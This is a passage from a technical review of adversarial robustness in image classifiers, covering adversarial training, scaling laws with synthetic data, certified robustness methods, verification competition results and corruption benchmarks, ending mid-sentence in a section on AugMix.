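Test accuracy usually levels off in ordinary training, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this robust overfitting in 2020. Their remedy was early stopping, or keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. They argued that early stopping alone could match the gains of most newer training losses. RobustBench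 lists their network at 53.4%, slightly above the TRADES network, although theirs is twice as wide.

The labels may be part of the cause. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, often led to robust overfitting. Softer labels, which leave some probability for other classes, improved robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues use label smoothing, a simple way to soften labels.

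Another common addition is weight averaging. Alongside the weights $\theta$ that training updates, the designer keeps a running average,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta ,$$

and uses $\bar\theta$ for the final network. With $\tau = 0.995$, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates and smooths out their fluctuations. RobustBench has one pair of entries that isolates the effect. The same architecture has 61.6% robust accuracy without averaging and 62.5% with it, and its clean accuracy also rises by 0.7 points.

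Extra data has helped much more. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a network trained on them for 100 rounds meets each one 100 times. A diffusion model trained on those images can generate millions of new ones with labels. RobustBench lists several versions of WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network with 70 layers and 16 times the usual number of channels:

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
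|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Real images from elsewhere | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million synthetic, newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training recipes differ in other ways, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the images alone. But the 2023 network used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 one and still did better, which suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as their number. It is less obvious why synthetic images help at all, since the generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs. One plausible reason is that new images make it harder for the classifier to memorise individual examples.

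### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far larger networks and more synthetic data could raise robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on images from seven generators. They measured each generator's quality by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. The training sets had 5 million to 100 million images, and each network trained on nearly every image only once, so the results show how much each additional new image helps.

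They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{b}}{D^{d}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{e},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the term in $N$ and more data shrinks the term in $D$. The last term remains however large both become, and it is higher when the synthetic images are worse. The formula predicted the losses for two generators that the team had left out of the fit. It fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, but a more complex formula that covered all seven led to similar conclusions.

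The formula also gives the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. With good synthetic images, the network and the training set should both grow roughly with the square root of the computation. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more data and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

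Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. They trained it on 300 million different synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, still had 71.7% robust accuracy.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues translate into 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations. An extrapolation this long is uncertain, and it assumes WideResNets and the training methods of the time, so a better method could change the formula's constants. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial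 Robustness*, a separate study, observes that the best networks are often very large ones from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

### Do attacked images still fit their labels?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the object in their label. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the people then classified the originals.

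On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this calculation. In a stricter count, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

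The study tested only three people, all members of the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so some of their errors came from images that were hard to recognise even without the perturbations. AutoAttack chose the perturbations to fool the network, so 90% is not an estimate of how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

Even so, the result undermines the usual justification for a budget of 8/255, which is that people would still give every perturbed image its original label. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's accuracy to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%, so the gap stays at 17 points.

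### The best current results

RobustBench still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 in spring 2026. RobustBench also has a ranking for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, and *RobustBench* covers ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The leading entries are:

| Test set | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
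|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks have 0% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks have higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, partly because the perturbation budget used for ImageNet is half as large.

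Several methods achieve higher reported robustness by adding a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse, for example, modifies the activations of the leading CIFAR-10 network and raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaces the added component's gradient with a smooth approximation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the original network.

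In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) claims higher robustness with a newer add-on, which replaces the last layer with one that measures how far an image's features lie from a typical example of each class. On the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the batch, so the same image can get different labels in different batches. Wang acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients, and tested it with attacks on two substitute models and with Square Attack. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, but Wang also designed the defence, and the gain is only 2.3 points.

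Small gains in robustness need strong tests, as results from Gonçalves and colleagues illustrate. They compared several add-on modules on ResNet-18, a small network with 44.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training. Two older modules raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by one to two points but lowered it under AutoAttack. Their own module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack.

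### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. One possible reason, based on Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, is that a robust network has to ignore patterns that help predict the label on ordinary data. Papers on defences rarely report how large the drop in accuracy is, because they don't include an ordinary network for comparison.

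Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. One comparison uses the best ordinary result on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. A fairer one uses an ordinary network with the same architecture. Bunzel could not always find a published result for exactly the same architecture, and used a related one for about half of the networks. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

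| Test set and budget | Against the best ordinary network | Against a similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary network reflects other differences as well as robustness. The best ImageNet result, 91.0%, comes from CoCa, a far larger model that Google pre-trained on billions of images. Bunzel also reports results without extra training data, but the best ImageNet figure there is again 91.0%, which suggests that those results still include pre-trained models. The comparisons between models with exactly the same architecture are the best evidence in the table, though there are only ten for CIFAR-100.

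These averages include networks from as early as 2018, and the loss of clean accuracy has since shrunk. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 93.7% clean accuracy, less than two points below the 95.3% that Bunzel uses for ordinary large WideResNets. But the leading network was trained on 300 million synthetic images that the ordinary network did not have. An ordinary network trained on the same images might be more accurate, in which case the small gap understates the loss from adversarial training.

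Combining two networks can recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading single network, but it requires running two networks. Much of the loss on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from using one network for both clean and robust accuracy.

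### How many images does a network accept as a cat?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why robustness is hard to achieve. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but also many images that look like noise to a person.

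To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and measure how many dimensions the resulting images fill. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $k$.

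For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. A second measure, which estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues' headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures, but the network's figure is far higher on both.

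They argue that a set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space of images passes close to every image, so a small perturbation is enough to reach it. They illustrate this by calculating the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. As the ellipsoid's own dimension increased from very low to 3,072, the average squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. The calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its full size, because a squared distance of 50 is an $\ell_2$ length of about 7, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74.

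Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that were further from random noise, though the sets of the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog and a deer. Every sample from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise.

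This correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could produce both, since it directly penalises a network for changing its prediction after a small perturbation. To test for causation, researchers would have to lower the dimension by some other method and measure whether robustness improved.

The measured dimensions may also be less independent of robustness than they seem. Random noise fills all 3,072 dimensions, so if a tiny change is enough to raise a network's confidence in noise above the 0.9 threshold, the resulting samples will nearly fill them too. The high dimension of ordinary networks then partly reflects how easily small changes fool them. The fixed threshold could also account for some of the difference in dimension, because it selects unusually convincing images for a robust network but fairly typical ones for an ordinary network. Salvatore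 and colleagues report that robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident even on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident.

The results show that current robust networks have not learned human-like categories, because even after the best adversarial training they assign a much wider range of images to a category than people do. Salvatore and colleagues also conclude that robustness requires a dimension close to that of natural images, but all 18 networks fall short of human robustness, so the results cannot establish what full robustness would require.

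### Other norms and larger perturbations

Adversarial training makes a network more robust to the perturbations it trains on, but protection against others can be much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the two standard budgets are an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The $\ell_2$ budget lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range, 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A perturbation that changes every colour value by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Training on only one budget therefore leaves out some perturbations that the other allows. *RobustBench* ranks networks for the two budgets separately.

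A designer can train against several kinds of attack at once by taking the worst result among them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\max_{\delta\in S_i} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where each $S_i$ is the set of perturbations that one budget allows. This costs more, because every update has to run every attack, and the network may do less well against each attack than one that trained on it alone. It also covers only the attacks that the designer thought to include.

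The choice of architecture can help with types of attack not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and also tested them against $\ell_2$ perturbations and $\ell_1$ perturbations (measured by the sum of the absolute changes). Small changes to the design and training improved robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and improved it even more for the other two kinds. The most important change was replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. Another approach is to keep updating the network as new attacks appear. Talluri describes work by Dai and colleagues that does this, with a penalty on the network's output scores during each round of training.

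Training at 8/255 also puts no direct constraint on the loss at 16/255, where an attacker's perturbations can be twice as large. One could train with a larger budget, but that makes more of the training labels wrong. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that even at 8/255, attacks during training can produce images that no longer fit their labels.

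## What robustness can be proved?

A failed attack leaves open the possibility that a better one would succeed. A certificate rules this out for a single input, because it is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction. If $s_i(x)$ is the network's score for label $i$ and the network predicts $y$, the proof has to establish that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{i\neq y}\;\big[s_y(x+\delta)-s_i(x+\delta)\big] > 0 .$$

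The difference in brackets is the margin of the predicted label over label $i$. As long as every margin stays positive, the prediction stays the same. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

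A certificate can also be useful after deployment, when nobody knows the correct label. If an attacker has changed an image by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered image, so a certificate for the altered image proves that the network gives both the same label.

Given enough time, a complete verifier produces either a proof of robustness or a perturbation that changes the prediction in every case. An incomplete verifier's proofs are just as valid, but it may also return "unknown", which can mean either that the network is vulnerable or that the method was too crude to find a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard and that the running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially in the worst case.

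### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the simplest incomplete methods. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer.

Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.5, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. A small layer computes $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_2 - x_1$. It then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to get $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose the margin of the predicted label is $0.3 - h_1 - h_2$. IBP proceeds as follows:

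1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The smallest possible $z_1$ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The range of $z_2$ is the same.
3. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The lower bound is negative, so the result is "unknown", even though the network is robust here. Only one of the two pixels can be brighter than the other, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never both positive, and the true minimum of the margin is 0.1. The bound is loose because IBP treats the two units as if they could vary independently. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and for a deep network with ordinary training the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

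### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. A common choice is to split on whether the input to a ReLU is positive or negative, because the function is linear on each side of zero. In the example, the verifier can split on the sign of $z_1$:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $z_2$ is zero or negative, so $h_2 = 0$. Since $h_1$ is at most 0.2, the margin is at least 0.1.
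- If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 0.2, so the margin is again at least 0.1.

The two cases cover every allowed image, which completes the proof. If the bound for one case had still been negative, the verifier would have split that case again. Once it has fixed the sign of every ReLU input, the network is linear within each case and the exact minimum is easy to compute, so the method is complete. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, for 50 ReLUs whose input signs are uncertain.

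Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Instead of an interval for each unit, the leading verifiers compute linear functions that lie above and below its output. When $z$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU output is never more than $0.5z + 0.1$. Adding this bound for both units gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \le 0.5\,(z_1 + z_2) + 0.2 = 0.2 ,$$

because $z_1$ and $z_2$ cancel. This proves a margin of 0.1 without any splitting. Linear bounds also lose precision in deeper networks, so verifiers combine them with branch and bound.

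### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. For the $\ell_2$ norm,

$$\|s(x+\delta)-s(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The gap between two scores changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. If the predicted label leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the prediction cannot change within the radius

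$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 4, the certified radius is 0.35. Once $L$ is known, certifying an input takes only one ordinary run of the network.

Finding a good value for $L$ is harder. A simple upper bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For a ten-layer network in which each factor is 2, the bound is 1,024 and the certified radius falls to 0.0014. The true constant is probably much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observe that bounds on the global Lipschitz constant tend to be very loose for expressive networks. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance over a batch of examples, can raise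 the constant further.

Designers can avoid the problem by building a network from layers that cannot stretch their input, which keeps the product at 1. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods have clearly led in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ by a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value, and $g(x)$ is the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

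$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I) .$$

Suppose $f$ gives the noisy copies label $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ predicts $A$ for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big) .$$

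Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the radius is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size up to just under 3/255.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The only known fact about $f$ is that it labels at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud $A$, so the proof has to allow for the classifier that loses the most $A$ votes when the cloud moves. This worst case is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of $A$ votes after the move is

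$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big) .$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst. A perturbation of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, so the majority is no longer certain. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a classifier with the same probabilities whose prediction changes.

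The exact probabilities are impossible to compute for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top label, then another 100,000 to estimate a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, and set $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% per image, so the expected number in a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten. On a single graphics card from 2018, a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

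Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence bound on $p_A$ stays just below 1, so the largest possible radius is about $3.8\sigma$. Taking more samples raises this limit very slowly.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Abstention creates another weakness, because an attacker who stays within the certified radius can still make the vote so close that the system often gives no answer.

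The amount of noise sets a balance between accuracy and radius. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, since an ordinary network does badly on them. With the best noise level for each radius, their results on ImageNet were:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
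| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small for photographs of this size. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet, gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 6.1.

Newer methods do better. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using a diffusion model still outperform its own on ImageNet, but its method runs 9 to 12 times faster. Researchers are also making smoothing practical on cheap hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes CIFAR-10 certificates computed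 with 10,000 samples per image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer.

### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, so even a complete verifier may run out of time before it gives an answer. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. Eight tools took part in 2024, and α,β-CROWN won (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools.

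Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the results for the 3,373 problems in the main track. Those for five of the tools were:

| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
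| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic, incomplete verifier. It looks for a counterexample with PGD, then tries linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail. It still solved 46% of the problems, so many of them don't need branch and bound.

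The incorrect results show that a certificate is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The organisers can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is detected only if someone finds a valid counterexample. On a set of 200 problems with small vision transformers, a tool called ACT submitted proofs for all of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT came tenth overall and had ten incorrect results on other problems. The designers of the transformer problems had removed most images for which PGD could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's score on it is therefore weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that other software can check.

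### How far proofs lag behind tests

The organisers count counterexamples as solutions and the designers choose the problems, so the 94% of competition problems solved is not the share of images that have certificates. Certified accuracy on a whole test set is a better measure of progress. One set of competition problems comes from small convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of these networks on 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each proof. The table compares three of these networks with the best CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

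| Test set | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Proof |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the certified network is less accurate on clean images than the best tested network is under attack. Lipschitz-based networks achieve certified accuracy above 35.49% at this budget.

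Slow verification explains part of the gap in some cases. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 has a higher clean accuracy (85.37%) but a lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, however, the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of images, so a faster verifier would hardly raise the certified accuracy of 35.49%.

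Most of the gap at 8/255 comes from how designers build and train the networks. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues write that the resulting networks are generally hard to verify. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound, usually one computed with IBP. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, which makes proofs easier but usually lowers clean accuracy.

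Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP has consistently given worse results. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make them harder to optimise. The best recent methods for ReLU networks combine IBP with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues do this with the help of a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Their loss is

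$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is a PGD perturbation computed against the student. The first term trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The second is the loss at the worst scores that the intervals allow. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and up to 5.4 percentage points more than a method that copies the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs.

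### Proofs against natural changes

A norm cannot describe fog or a slanted handwriting style, but a generative model can learn such changes from examples. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained a generator that takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and produces an altered image. Different values of $z$ give different versions of the same kind of change, such as more or less fog. They then fed the generator's output into the classifier and treated the two as one network. For a fixed image $x$, the verifier tries to prove that the prediction stays correct for every $z$ with $\|z\| \le r$.

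The generator's last layer was hard to verify because it uses the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve with no linear pieces to split into cases. Wu and colleagues first enclose the curve between two straight lines. If the verifier then finds a counterexample, they check whether it is real or exists only because the lines are loose. If it isn't real, they tighten the bounds around that point and try again.

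They tested a classifier of handwritten digits on 100 correctly classified images, allowing 20 minutes for each proof. For shear, which slants the digits, they certified 76 images at $r = 0.1$, but only 4 at $r = 0.2$ and none at $r = 0.5$. (The radius $r$ limits the generator's input, so doubling it does not necessarily double the angle of the slant.) Changes in brightness were much easier, with 99, 96 and 89 images certified at the same radii. For fog on CIFAR-10, the numbers were 84, 64 and 11. The classifier does not necessarily get the uncertified images wrong, because the verifier may have run out of time.

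Verifiers have since improved. VNN-COMP includes 72 problems that connect a generator of sheared digits to a classifier. In 2026, six tools solved all of them, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

Wu and colleagues also found that networks with similar test accuracy can differ greatly in provable robustness. On sheared digits from the generator, a network trained on PGD examples had 79.5% accuracy, and one trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method for distribution shift, had 78.7%. At $r = 0.1$, the verifier certified 73.8% of images for the PGD network but 37.0% for the other. A network trained on images with the expected shift did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of images certified. These certificates are weaker than those for the 100 images because they rule out only a chosen wrong label.

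All these proofs depend on the quality of the generative model. They cover only the images that the generator can produce within the radius, and a real slanted digit may not be among them. Earlier theoretical work by Wong and Kolter shows that, under favourable conditions, a real shifted image is likely to be close to one the generator can produce. This does not certify the network's prediction on the real image, since a small difference can change the prediction. The generator can also distort a digit until it no longer fits its label, so that the verifier reports a correct classification as a fault. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect both the generated images and the counterexamples.

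## Which training methods target distribution shift?

Training methods for distribution shift differ mainly in what they assume about the set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that the network may encounter. Data augmentation assumes that a program can imitate the shift. Group methods assume that inputs in deployment will be a new mixture of groups already in the training data. Domain generalisation methods train on data from several sources and assume that patterns that hold in all of them will also hold in a new one.

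### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of images that keep their original labels. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach to common image corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. The four categories of corruption are noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital distortions such as JPEG compression.

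Fog often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates on the two aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error on each corruption $c$ by AlexNet's error on the same images:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} ,$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. If a network misclassifies 60% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 75. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

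A ResNet-50 trained on clean images has an mCE of 76.7, but its error rate on clean images is also far lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet when they measured only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images.

Their protocol discourages training on the test corruptions, and asks researchers who do to disclose it, because a network can memorise a particular distortion. Vasiljevic and colleagues, for example, found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle other types.

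### AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, looked for augmentations varied enough to prevent this memorisation. A long chain of random changes produces variety but can make an image unrecognisable. AugMix instead blends several short chains:

1. Make three altered copies of the image, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels.
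2. Average the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

AugMix does this twice for each image $x$, which gives three versions with predicted class probabilities $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $M$ is the average of the three predictions, the training loss is

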